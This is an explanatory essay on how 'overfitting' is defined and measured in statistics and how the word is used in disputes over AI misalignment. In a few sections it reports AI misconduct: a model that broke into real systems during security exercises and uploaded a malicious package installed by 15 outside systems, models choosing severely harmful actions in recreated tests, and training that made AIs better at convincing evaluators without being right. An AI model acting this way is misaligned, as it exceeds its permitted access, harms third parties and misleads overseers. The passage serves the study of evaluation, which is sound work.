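# What "overfitting" means in statistics and in disputes over AI misalignment

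## What it means for a trained model to generalise

An overfitted model matches the data it was fitted to very closely but does worse on new data, because part of what it matched was noise in the measurements or quirks of the particular sample. The term comes from statistics and is older than machine learning. People now also use it in arguments about whether AI systems behave badly, where it often has a different meaning.

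*Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of 2019 University of Edinburgh course notes by Iain Murray and Arno Onken, shows several curves fitted to the same few points. The simplest, a quadratic, is too stiff to follow the points. The most flexible, a ninth-order polynomial, follows them most closely, and Murray and Onken describe it as "showing clear signs of overfitting". The error on the points used for fitting kept falling as the curves grew more flexible. On points they had set aside, the error was lowest for the fifth-order curve, though the fourth- to seventh-order curves did about equally well.

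The other remark comes from *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes training a small language model further on made-up stories and then asking it ordinary questions. One question came from somebody who had never dived and planned to try a friend's scuba gear in the ocean. The model replied with a long comic ramble, with some safety checks lost among the jokes. An automatic judge marked many replies like this as misaligned. The post does not count them as evidence of a broad change in the model's character, because a story-like reply to a serious question is "basically a case of overfitting".

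Murray and Onken are talking about new points from the same source as the old ones, while the post is about questions unlike anything in a collection of stories. Both uses may be reasonable, but they involve different claims, and evidence for one need not support the other.

### Error on old examples and on new ones

A spam filter is a function f that turns any input x, the text of a message, into a prediction f(x). Each training example pairs an input x with the right answer, or label, y (spam or not spam), and training adjusts the numbers inside f. The examples come from the training distribution, a probability distribution p(x, y) that fixes how likely each combination of message and label is.

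A loss, L(y, f(x)), puts a number on each mistake. For a spam filter it might be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. For a curve it is usually the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, (y − f(x))². Two averages of the loss then matter:

- Training error is the average loss over the n training examples: (1/n) × the sum of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).
- Expected error on new data is the average loss over everything that the source could produce, with each pair weighted by its probability: E[L(y, f(x))].

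*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) calls these the empirical risk and the theoretical (or true) risk. Training lowers the empirical risk. Developers want a low true risk, which they can rarely calculate because p is almost always unknown. Murray and Onken remark that if p were known, learning would be unnecessary.

A model can have the lowest possible average error on its training data and still have a high average error on new data. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the simplest case, a lookup table that stores every training input with its answer and returns a fixed default for any other input. Its training error is as low as possible, but it has no practical value. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, gives an everyday example, a filter that memorises every message its user has marked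 as spam.

Suppose that three in ten messages from the source are spam, no message ever repeats, and the table's default is "not spam". Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on three in ten new messages. A program that has never processed an example and answers "not spam" to everything has the same error rate on new messages.

The second, constant program gives the same answer as the table on every new message, so its expected error is also 30%, but so is its training error. The table therefore has a large generalisation gap (expected error minus training error) and the constant program has none, although there is no reason to prefer either. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the general point that good generalisation, in this technical sense, means only that the training error is a good estimate of the expected error, which can still be large.

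Practitioners can't compute expected error directly, so they estimate it with a held-out test. They set some examples aside before training, keep them out of every decision about the model, and average the loss on them at the end. The lookup table scores about 30% on such a test, which shows that it hasn't generalised. Bandeira and colleagues warn against treating the held-out estimate as the expected error, because doing so can hide the noise in a small test set, the effects of reusing the same test data, and any change in the source of the data.

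"Overfitting" has no precise boundary, and no official definition to which the parties to a dispute over a chatbot could appeal. Murray and Onken quote Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, which says that a model overfits if some alternative has a larger training error but a smaller expected error. They object that almost every fitted model would meet that condition, and they keep the word only as a useful shorthand. But IEEE's *Overfitting*, a short reference entry from the engineers' association, ties the word to poor performance on new data "drawn from the same distribution", and Mitchell's definition rests on the same idea.

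### Three kinds of new case

"New data" can mean an unseen example from the same source, the same task presented differently, or a different task or setting. People, including technical writers, easily switch between these meanings. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) first describes generalisation as good performance on unseen points from the training distribution. It then gives the example of a dog whose owner teaches it to sit at the word "sit". The dog has generalised if it also sits when another person says the word, and it is "overfitting" if it sits only at the exact sound from its training.

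The example treats two different failures as one. A dog that responds only to the exact sounds of its lessons has memorised them like a lookup table, so it will also ignore the owner's next "sit", which is an unseen example from the same source. A dog that always obeys its owner but ignores strangers has learned the owner's command, and fails only when the command comes in a new voice. Testing on held-out recordings of the owner would reveal the first failure but not the second.

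For a changed setting, Murray and Onken point to a case from medicine. Models fitted to the records of pneumonia patients suggested that having asthma lowers a patient's risk. The pattern was in the records, but selection effects had put it there. A model that relies on it can still predict well on other records from the same source, since the same selection shaped those as well. A doctor who used the model to decide which patients could safely go without treatment would be giving it a different job, and there the pattern could do real harm. (Rules of this type, which work on the training distribution and fail elsewhere, go by the name of shortcuts.)

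A held-out test measures error only on unseen examples from the same source. Each held-out example is a fresh draw from p, so the average loss over many of them approaches the expected error under p. If the situations that matter come from another distribution q, the test does not estimate the error under q. A larger test set only makes the estimate under p more precise. Murray and Onken call the assumption that test items come from the distribution of interest "a big assumption, that's usually wrong", because most systems drift over time.

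So someone has to decide what the source is, and that decision determines what the test can detect. Suppose a hospital has a hundred scans from each of fifty patients. Shuffling all the scans and setting a tenth aside tests the model on new scans of patients it has already seen. Setting five patients aside tests it on new patients. The IEEE entry recommends splitting grouped data like this by group, here by patient, because splitting by scan makes the estimate too optimistic. For records that run through time, the usual practice is to train on the earliest, test on the latest, and expect a worse score. Careful splitting can therefore test for some foreseeable changes, but not for changes nobody thought of.

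### Language models and misalignment

A language model is an AI model trained on a large amount of text for language tasks such as answering questions, summarising or translating. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model typically predicts the next fragment of a text, over and over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of examples at this stage in the billions or trillions.

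A prompt is the input someone gives a language model, such as a question, a document, or instructions about the role it should play. The same request can be worded in any number of ways, so language models routinely receive the same task in different forms, which rarely happens with a curve fitted to data.

Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, usually a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. A fine-tuned model has two training distributions, one from pre-training and one from fine-tuning, which causes much confusion. An answer that looks bizarre next to the fine-tuning examples may be ordinary in the pre-training text.

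In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, rather than supplying a right answer for the model to match. The reward may come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The training examples are tasks or simulated worlds in which the model acts, and an unseen example is another task or world from the same source.

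By the definition that Bengio and colleagues give, an AI is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities against what people intend or value, or against their norms. The people in question may be its developers, its users or society as a whole. The definition does not mention training error or expected error, so showing that a behaviour is overfitting does not show that it isn't misalignment. Loss and reward measure how well a model meets the target its developers wrote down. If that target was wrong, a model can meet it equally well on old and new examples, leaving no generalisation gap, and still be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. This could happen without any failure to generalise from old examples to new ones.

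Much of the evidence about misalignment also comes from situations that researchers built for the purpose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the usual design. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. The paper warns that findings from such staged conditions are easy to misread. The obvious worry is that bad behaviour in them may not carry over to ordinary use.

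The same worry applies to good behaviour in tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its scope.

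Anthropic later recreated elements of the incidents as tests. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about these figures because the tests, unlike the incidents, were simulations. It describes designing tests that represent a system's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem, which in the terms set out above means that nobody yet knows how to draw a held-out sample from the situations that matter most.

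### Four questions for a disputed case

When somebody calls a model overfitted, or denies that it is, four questions bring out what the claim amounts to:

1. What was fitted, and by whom?
2. To which sample?
3. What would count as new data?
4. Was the difference measured?

The words "by whom" are there because people, as well as training algorithms, fit things to data, as when they try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Murray and Onken describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, who understood overfitting well but still gradually adjusted an entry to the public leaderboard. The entry reached second place, but when the organisers re-ranked everyone on a second test set, it fell below one of the organisers' own baselines. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until a model misbehaves, or until it stops misbehaving, may be doing the same thing.

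Generalisation is easy to define for the ninth-order polynomial. A fitting routine chose the curve's ten coefficients using a few points. The new data were more points from the same source, and Murray and Onken plotted the error on both sets.

The model in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* was fine-tuned for 500 steps on a synthetic collection of fiction. The paper then tested it on 48 questions that earlier researchers had fixed in advance, on subjects far from fiction, and measured how often a judge model marked its answers as misaligned, with 15 answers to each question. This measured the model's behaviour on a different task from the one it was trained on. Showing overfitting in the statistical sense would have required comparing the model's loss on the stories it was trained on with its loss on stories from the same collection that were left out of training.

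## Three textbook measures: the gap, the variance and the memorised noise

On the strict statistical view, overfitting is a fault in how a model relates to its own training distribution, and anyone who alleges it should be able to measure it. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) take this view in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*. They write in a checklist for students that if the test data are very different from the training data, a poor result is "a failure to generalize, not exactly an overfitting problem".

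This strictness matters in practice. Two standard remedies for overfitting are to collect more examples from the same source and to use a less flexible model. If the source was the wrong one, more examples from it will help little. For example, training the fiction-trained model on another thousand comic stories would probably not improve its advice on diving.

Among people who agree on all this, some measure the generalisation gap, some the variance, and some how much noise the model has absorbed. Bandeira and colleagues write that overfitting occurs when a too-flexible model fits noise, and shortly afterwards that it shows up as large variance. They treat fitting noise and having large variance as the same thing, which is nearly true in the simplest textbook case.

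### The gap

For a model f and n training examples, the generalisation gap is

gap(f) = E[L(y, f(x))] − (1/n) × the sum of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

In practice, people report the held-out error minus the training error. This only estimates the gap, because the held-out error is an estimate of the expected error on new data.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the test set. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, uses a standard bound for losses between 0 and 1. With m held-out examples, the chance that the held-out error differs from the expected error by more than ε is less than 2 × exp(−2ε²m). For 1,000 examples and a difference of 0.05, the bound is about 1.3%. For 100 examples it is above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

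The bound does not apply to the training error, even though the training examples came from the same source in the same way. Schmidt traces the difference to the order of events. The model is already fixed when the held-out test examples arrive, so their losses are independent draws from a single distribution. The training examples come first and determine the model, so a different set would have produced a different model, with different losses on every example.

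### The variance

*The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019) defines overfitting as high variance with low bias. Suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample from the same source, and record its prediction at one input x. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, m(x), and the bias is the distance from m(x) to the true value.

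For squared error, bias and variance add up neatly. Let the outcome at x be y = g(x) + e, where g(x) is the true value and e is noise with mean zero and variance s². Let f(x) be the prediction after training on one sample. Adding and subtracting m(x) splits the error on a new outcome into three parts:

y − f(x) = e + [g(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f(x)].

Now square both sides and average over training samples and over the new noise. This produces three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. Two of them contain e, which has mean zero and is independent of the training sample. The other multiplies a constant, g(x) − m(x), by a quantity that averages to zero because m(x) is the average prediction. What remains is

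E[(y − f(x))²] = s² + [g(x) − m(x)]² + E[(f(x) − m(x))²],

or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

This is the bias-variance decomposition, and it holds for any way of fitting a model, linear or not, as long as the new noise is independent of the training data. It does not imply that lowering the bias must raise the variance, although many textbooks teach this as a general rule. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* mainly argues that the rule fails for neural networks.

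Variance is harder to measure than the gap. One trained model is enough to compute the gap between training error and held-out error, but variance is a property of the training procedure, so estimating it requires training several times on different samples. This takes seconds for a curve through twenty points, but for a large language model it would multiply the cost of training, so people arguing about one finished model will rarely have that evidence.

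### The noise

*Overfitting and Underfitting*, a set of teaching slides from LMU Munich, defines overfitting as picking up noise or artifacts in the training data. Noise here means the part of an outcome that the inputs do not determine. A model that reproduces this noise has memorised something that will be different the next time the same input occurs.

This definition is hard to apply directly to real data because nobody knows which part of an outcome was noise. Ghojogh and Crowley get round this by changing one training outcome slightly, refitting the model, and measuring how far its prediction at that same input moves. With a straight line fitted to many points, the prediction hardly moves, while with a curve that passes through every point, it moves as far as the outcome did. They treat the sum of these sensitivities over all the training points as a measure of the model's complexity,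 or of its overfitting.

### One example, measured three ways

Suppose a farmer gives each of twenty plots a different dose of fertiliser and weighs the harvest. The true relation between dose and yield is a straight line, and weather and soil add noise with variance s² to each yield. Next year the farmer will use the same doses on the same plots, but the noise will be new. Statisticians call this a fixed design because the inputs stay the same and only the outcomes vary.

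The farmer fits a curve with d adjustable coefficients by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on this year's yields. A straight line has two coefficients. A ninth-order polynomial, like the most flexible curve in the Edinburgh notes, has ten. Both are correctly specified, meaning they can represent the truth exactly, because a straight line is a ninth-order polynomial with eight of its coefficients set to zero.

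The algebra is easiest to follow as geometry. Treat the n yields as a single point in n-dimensional space. The curves with d coefficients form a flat d-dimensional surface in that space, and least squares picks the point on the surface nearest to the data. The true curve already lies on the surface, so the fit leaves it alone. The noise points in a random direction, with an expected squared length of s² along each of the n perpendicular axes. The fit keeps the part of the noise that lies along the surface, which is d axes' worth, and leaves the other n − d as error. Everything else follows:

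- The fit absorbs a share d/n of the noise (in squared length), or s²d/n per plot.
- The expected training error is what remains, s²(1 − d/n).
- The expected error on next year's yields is s²(1 + d/n), because the new noise contributes s² and the old noise, now built into the curve, contributes another s²d/n.
- The bias is zero, so the variance is s²d/n.

The gap, which is the error on fresh outcomes minus the training error, is 2s²d/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) point out in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that this figure is exact. With n = 20 and s² = 1, the numbers are as follows.

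| | Straight line (d = 2) | Ninth-order curve (d = 10) | Curve through every point (d = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected training error | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected error on fresh outcomes | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of noise absorbed | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The result in the last column is not specific to polynomials. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows that any model passing through every training point has an expected error of 2s² on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, however many parameters it has. At new inputs, such models can differ a great deal, and some predict well.

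All three measures rise fivefold between the straight line and the ninth-order curve, because all three depend on the same absorbed noise. That noise lowers the training error by s²d/n and raises the error in predicting next year's yields by the same amount, so the gap is 2s²d/n. If the farmer repeated the experiment with the same doses, only the absorbed noise would change the fitted curve, so the variance is s²d/n, half the gap. Somebody who learned statistics on examples like this one could use the three definitions interchangeably for years without getting a wrong answer.

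The example also supports the claim about remedies. If the farmer had 200 plots instead of 20, the ninth-order curve's gap would fall from 1.0 to 0.1.

### Where the measures separate

Small changes to the example can affect the gap and the variance by different amounts. Ridge regression, a common remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors. Bandeira and colleagues show that this shrinks the fit along each direction of the surface, by an amount that depends on the data and the size of the penalty. If the penalty halves the fit in all ten directions of the ninth-order curve, the gap falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5. The variance falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, because it is a squared quantity. The gap is then four times the variance, and the penalty will usually have introduced some bias as well. The remedy therefore looks less effective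 when judged by the gap alone than by the variance alone.

These figures also depend on the doses being fixed, whereas most machine learning is about new inputs, such as messages that nobody has sent before. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares the expected error at new random inputs is at least as large as at the old ones, and it can be much larger. Suppose each plot had ten normally distributed measurements with mean zero instead of the powers of a single dose. The variance at new inputs would then be s²d/(n − d − 1), which is 1.11 instead of 0.5. The training error would still be 0.5, but the expected error on new cases would rise from 1.5 to 2.11.

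Curth goes further and argues that much textbook intuition about overfitting comes from the fixed design and fails outside it. One of Curth's simulations uses k nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome of the k training examples closest to a new input. With k = 1, the method copies the outcome of the nearest example, so its training error is zero. Curth generated 100 training examples from a known formula with five inputs and tested the method on 100 new ones. Even with no noise in the data, averaging over several neighbours predicted the new outcomes better than copying the nearest one.

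In that noise-free run the one-neighbour model has a gap, since its error is zero on old inputs and positive on new ones. But it has memorised no noise, because there was none. If the training inputs stay fixed, it has no variance either, since rerunning the experiment would give the same outcomes. The whole gap is bias, which arises because the nearest training example is not in the same place as the new input. So this model may well be overfitted by the gap definition, though it can't be by the noise definition.

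### Held-out error that rises during training

Practitioners often rely on a fourth sign, which is how the training error and the held-out error change during training. Most modern models learn in many small steps, so practitioners can compute both errors after every pass through the data. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli describe a typical textbook picture in which both errors fall at first, then the held-out error rises while the training error keeps falling. Schmidt describes the corresponding practice of early stopping, which means ending training when the held-out error stops improving.

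A positive gap between training and held-out error doesn't mean that held-out error is rising. Suppose the training error is 0.40 and the held-out error 0.50 after ten passes, 0.20 and 0.40 after twenty, and 0.10 and 0.45 after thirty. Between the tenth and twentieth passes, the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, yet the model gets better at predicting new examples. Held-out error rises only after the twentieth pass. Someone who stopped at the tenth pass because a gap had appeared would have a held-out error of 0.50, when ten more passes would have reduced it to 0.40.

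The farmer's curves show the same contrast without any training steps. Even the straight line, which is the right model with no unnecessary terms, has a gap of 0.2. Each coefficient beyond the second lowers the expected training error by 0.05 and raises the expected error on fresh outcomes by 0.05. Estimating anything from a finite sample normally produces a gap, but a rising held-out error suggests that the last increase in flexibility, or the last stretch of training, was a mistake.

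We can't check a model for this sign if nobody kept its intermediate results. If people use the held-out examples to decide when to stop training, the model comes to depend on those examples too, and Schmidt warns that this puts them in the same position as training examples.

### How large a gap?

Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli, who teach at the University of Groningen, collected mistakes about overfitting from homework and exams. The most common was to diagnose overfitting from the training loss alone, for instance because it had reached zero. One student wrote that the two losses "differ by 0.5 units, my model is surely overfitting". Others thought that 10,000 data points, or earlier training on a large image collection, made overfitting impossible. The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell how widespread each mistake is.

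The two lecturers argue that students learn overfitting as a yes-or-no condition when it is a matter of degree. Almost every fitted model has some gap, and how large it must be to count as overfitting is "a judgment call". They found no clear guidelines in the literature.

A fixed threshold for the gap, such as 0.5, could not work because the size of the gap depends on the units. If the farmer weighed the harvest in kilograms instead of tonnes, every squared error would be a million times larger, and so would the gap. Some training methods can also make the gap negative. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a neural network during training, which can leave the training loss higher than the held-out loss.

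Schmidt lets the user choose a tolerance ε and says that a model ε-overfits if its training error is more than ε below its expected error. This makes an accusation of overfitting testable. Suppose the true gap is at most 0.05. With 1,000 held-out examples and losses between 0 and 1, the chance of a difference of more than 0.1 between training and held-out error is then at most 1.3%. A difference above 0.1 is therefore good evidence that something is wrong.

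A surprising gap does not by itself prove overfitting. Schmidt lists three possible explanations: an unlucky test sample, a model that really does fail to generalise, or test examples that came from a different source. Calculating the gap does not show which explanation is correct. Someone has to check where the test examples came from, and on the strict view the gap can't be called overfitting until they have.

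A large gap doesn't show that a model is bad, either. Schmidt concedes that the gap may not matter if the held-out error is low enough for the job. The drawback is not knowing how much better a model of that kind could have done.

Even careful writers are inconsistent about whether failure on data from a different source counts as overfitting. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli discuss students who train a model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then test it on digits drawn in painting software. The model fails, and the checklist would class this as a failure to generalise rather than overfitting. Yet the same paper recommends having students test a model on images from the internet to show that every model can overfit on some test data. Since two lecturers use the word both ways within a few pages of a paper about this exact confusion, people arguing about chatbots are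 unlikely to use it more consistently.

### The gap concept and the simplicity concept

Writers also disagree about what an overfitted model is worse than. *What is overfitting?*, the abstract of a talk by Nico Formánek, a philosopher of science at the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, separates two concepts that the literature tends to conflate. Under the gap concept, a model overfits if its training error is very different from its test error, or from the lowest error any model could achieve. Under the simplicity concept, a model overfits if a simpler model generalises better in the same setting.

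The farmer's curves satisfy both concepts, since the ninth-order curve has the larger gap and the simpler straight line predicts better. But suppose that the true relation bends, so that the best straight line misses it by 0.6 in average squared error, while a ninth-order curve can still represent it exactly. This adds 0.6 to the line's error on both old and new outcomes, giving 1.5 and 1.7, so its gap is still 0.2. The ninth-order curve still has errors of 0.5 and 1.5, so it now predicts better than the line even though its gap, 1.0, is five times as large. It may be overfitted on the gap concept, depending on the tolerance, but comparing it with the line provides no reason to call it overfitted on the simplicity concept.

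Tom Mitchell's definition, which Murray and Onken found too broad, also compares two models, but it ranks them by training error rather than simplicity. That is an advantage, since training error is a number and simplicity, as Formánek puts it, is usually "in the eye of the beholder". Counting coefficients works for polynomials, but it is much less obvious how to decide which of two neural networks is simpler.

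In the later slides *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, Formánek (2025) collects six ideas of overfitting from statistics and machine learning and reduces them to three: a model that does not generalise, a model that is too complex and does not generalise, and a model whose training error is lower than it should be. If "lower than it should be" means below the noise level, even the farmer's straight line overfits by the third definition, because its expected training error is 0.9 when the noise has variance 1.

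In an HLRS abstract, Formánek argues against keeping only the gap concept, because the suspicion of complicated models is too well established to discard lightly. The suspicion is connected to an old argument in the philosophy of science about whether a theory adjusted to fit the data is worse than one that predicted them independently, and Formánek thinks that in general it is not. On this view, the adjustment counts against a theory only when a rival has equally good support from other sources, and people prefer the simpler model because they use simplicity as a stand-in for that support. This explains why the simplicity concept persists but does not make it easier to apply, since, as Formánek accepts, there is no general method for measuring how well supported a model is.

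The slides illustrate the worry with a joke by the statistician David Freedman. Kepler travels through a modern statistics course, learns least squares, and fits the best circular orbit to the observations of Mars. One observation does not fit, so Kepler adds a variable that applies to that observation alone, and publishes. In the terms of the farmer's example, the extra coefficient fits one data point exactly, so its training error is zero. The historical Kepler also improved his fit to the data, by replacing circles with ellipses, but Formánek argues that he had physical and religious reasons for the choice that did not come from the data.

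## Models that fit every example and still predict well

Many neural networks fit every training example, including mislabeled ones, and still predict new cases well. In these models, the gap, the variance and the absorbed noise no longer rise and fall together. The networks are exceptions to the rule in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* that a model with zero training error is overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". The farmer's curve through all twenty points follows that rule, since its error on fresh outcomes is twice the noise.

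### Random labels

In the best-known experiment, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on it with the same settings they had used for the original labels. Because the new labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could learn nothing from them that would help with a new picture.

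The networks fitted the random labels anyway. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for three networks trained without the usual remedies for overfitting:

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

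Guessing would score 10% on the test. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

This was a problem for theorists, who had explained a small generalisation gap by limited capacity, meaning that the model could not have fitted just any set of labels. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is roughly how well a class of models can match random labels. By that measure, these networks have about as much capacity as possible. A bound based on capacity alone must also hold for the random-label run, where the gap is 90 points, so it can't explain why the same network has a gap of 14 points on true labels.

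*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the reply that training in practice restricts a seemingly flexible network to simple functions. A simple class of functions would have a small gap between training and test error. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would have been high as well, but it was close to zero.

Explicit remedies for overfitting don't explain the result either. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random image cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such remedies can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy. According to a LessWrong post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, theorists next tried bounds that depend on the data, but a later paper by Nagarajan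 and Kolter cast doubt on those too.

The experiment shows that neither a perfect training score nor the ability to memorise is enough to infer that a model will predict poorly, but it does not show that fitting every example is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Even on true labels, the plain network in the table has a gap of almost 48 points between training and test accuracy, which many people would call overfitting.

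Unlike a lookup table, a network that memorises labels can also learn general properties of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on random labels and then trained further on fresh images. Training on random labels sometimes helped the later training, because the networks had already learned such properties. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

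### The second descent

In the usual textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model becomes more flexible and then rising. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) continued the curve past the point where the model can fit every training example, which they call the interpolation threshold. Test error peaks there and then falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

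Their clearest case uses 10,000 handwritten digits. The model computes a fixed set of random features of each image and adjusts only the weight on each feature, so the number of features sets its flexibility. With 10,000 features, it has just enough to fit every example, and it is useless for classifying new ones. With many more features, its training error is still zero, but it predicts better than any model with fewer than 10,000.

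The extra features help because of how the procedure chooses among exact fits. At the threshold there is generally only one exact fit, and the procedure must use it, however large its weights. Beyond the threshold there are infinitely many, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding features gives it more fits to choose from, so it can find a smoother one. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with two curves through the same ten points. The curve built from 40 features has a weight vector of length about 695 (after scaling), while the one built from 4,000 has a length of about 159 and looks much smoother.

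Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits. With ten classes, the network's threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or one for each example and class. By the same rule, a network trained on ImageNet would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many such networks had. Belkin and colleagues therefore think the old U-shaped curve is the better guide for such cases. The threshold depends on the amount of data, so a large model is not necessarily past it.

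### Where the noise goes

Double descent leaves unexplained how a model can fit noisy outcomes exactly and still predict well, since one would expect all the noise it has absorbed to spoil its predictions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the noise does this. A variation on the farmer's example shows the mechanism.

Suppose that the farmer now works twenty different plots each year. Yield depends on one soil measurement, plus noise with variance 1. The farmer also records 1,000 trivial measurements that have no effect on yield and hardly vary between plots. Together they have a hundredth of the variance of the useful one. All the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and the farmer writes them, and the yields, as differences from their averages. With 1,001 coefficients and twenty yields, many exact fits exist,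 and the farmer takes the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Three things then happen:

1. The useful measurement varies far more than any trivial one, so a modest coefficient on it can do what would otherwise take enormous coefficients. The real pattern in the yields therefore ends up there, almost undistorted.
2. The fit still has to match the noise, and only the trivial measurements are left for that. Each plot's 1,000 trivial readings act like a fingerprint, nearly uncorrelated with those of the other plots. The fit can attach a correction to each fingerprint without disturbing the rest.
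3. A new plot has its own fingerprint, which resembles none of the old ones. It picks up a tiny part of each of the twenty corrections, with random signs, and they mostly cancel. On average they add 19/(1,000 − 20), or about 0.02, to the squared error.

The next table compares this exact fit with an ordinary least-squares fit that uses only the useful measurement.

| | Useful measurement only | Exact fit with 1,000 trivial measurements |
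|---|---|---|
| Expected training error | 0.95 | 0 |
| Share of noise absorbed | 5% | 100% |
| Expected error, new outcomes on the old plots | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| Expected error, new plots | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Gap, new plots | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| Variance, new plots | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The exact fit has absorbed twenty times as much noise and has ten times the gap, yet it predicts new plots almost as well. In *Discussion on generalization and margins*, slides for a statistics meeting, Hsu (2020) noted that researchers use "generalization error" for both the test error and the gap, but that the test error is the one they care about. The choice matters a great deal here because the two fits differ greatly in the gap but little in test error.

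The expected error on new plots also depends on the number of trivial measurements. With 40 instead of 1,000, it is about 2.1, and with 21 it is about 21. When there are barely enough measurements to fit every plot, the plots' fingerprints overlap, so correcting the prediction for one plot changes the predictions for others, and the coefficients have to become huge to fit them all. This rise in error is the peak in the curves that Belkin and colleagues drew.

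The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers arbitrary patterns of variance. Sort the independent directions in the input data by how much they vary, and let k be the number of important ones. (Formally, k is the smallest number for which the total variance of the remaining directions, divided by the largest of them, is at least a constant times n.) Let R be the effective number of the others, which is the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. The extra error due to noise is then, up to constant factors,

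s² × (k/n + n/R).

In the farmer's case, k is 1 and R is 1,000, so this is 1/20 + 20/1,000, or 0.07, close to the 0.08 in the table. An exact fit is harmless only if there are few important directions and far more unimportant ones than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the exact fit will distort the real pattern.

These conditions are demanding, and they concern linear regression. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the model is misspecified because the true relation isn't linear in the inputs, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients generally won't approach the best linear prediction, however much data there is. The theorem shows that a model can fit noise harmlessly, but someone who thinks this happened in a particular neural network still has to test the network on new cases.

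### Old inputs and new inputs

The exact fit in the table has an error of 2.00 on the old plots and 1.08 on new ones. Curth argues that measuring error at new inputs instead of old ones partly explains how models can fit every example and still predict well. At the old inputs, every exact fit has the same error, so a second descent can't occur there. Curth confirmed this with linear regressions on 100 examples. As the number of features grew past 100, the error at new inputs peaked and fell again, while the error at the old inputs stayed flat.

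Curth borrows the term "spiked-smooth" for models that fit harmlessly in this way. Their predictions spike narrowly at each training example to match its outcome and are smooth in between. A random forest grown until it fits every example copies a single outcome at each training input, but at a new input it can average over several neighbours. The one-nearest-neighbour method can't average because it copies a single outcome at every input.

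The old worry about memorising training data therefore still applies wherever the same inputs come up again. Curth gives the example of records so coarse that different people have identical entries. A model that has memorised one person's outcome will then predict it for the next person with the same entry.

### The case for dropping the word

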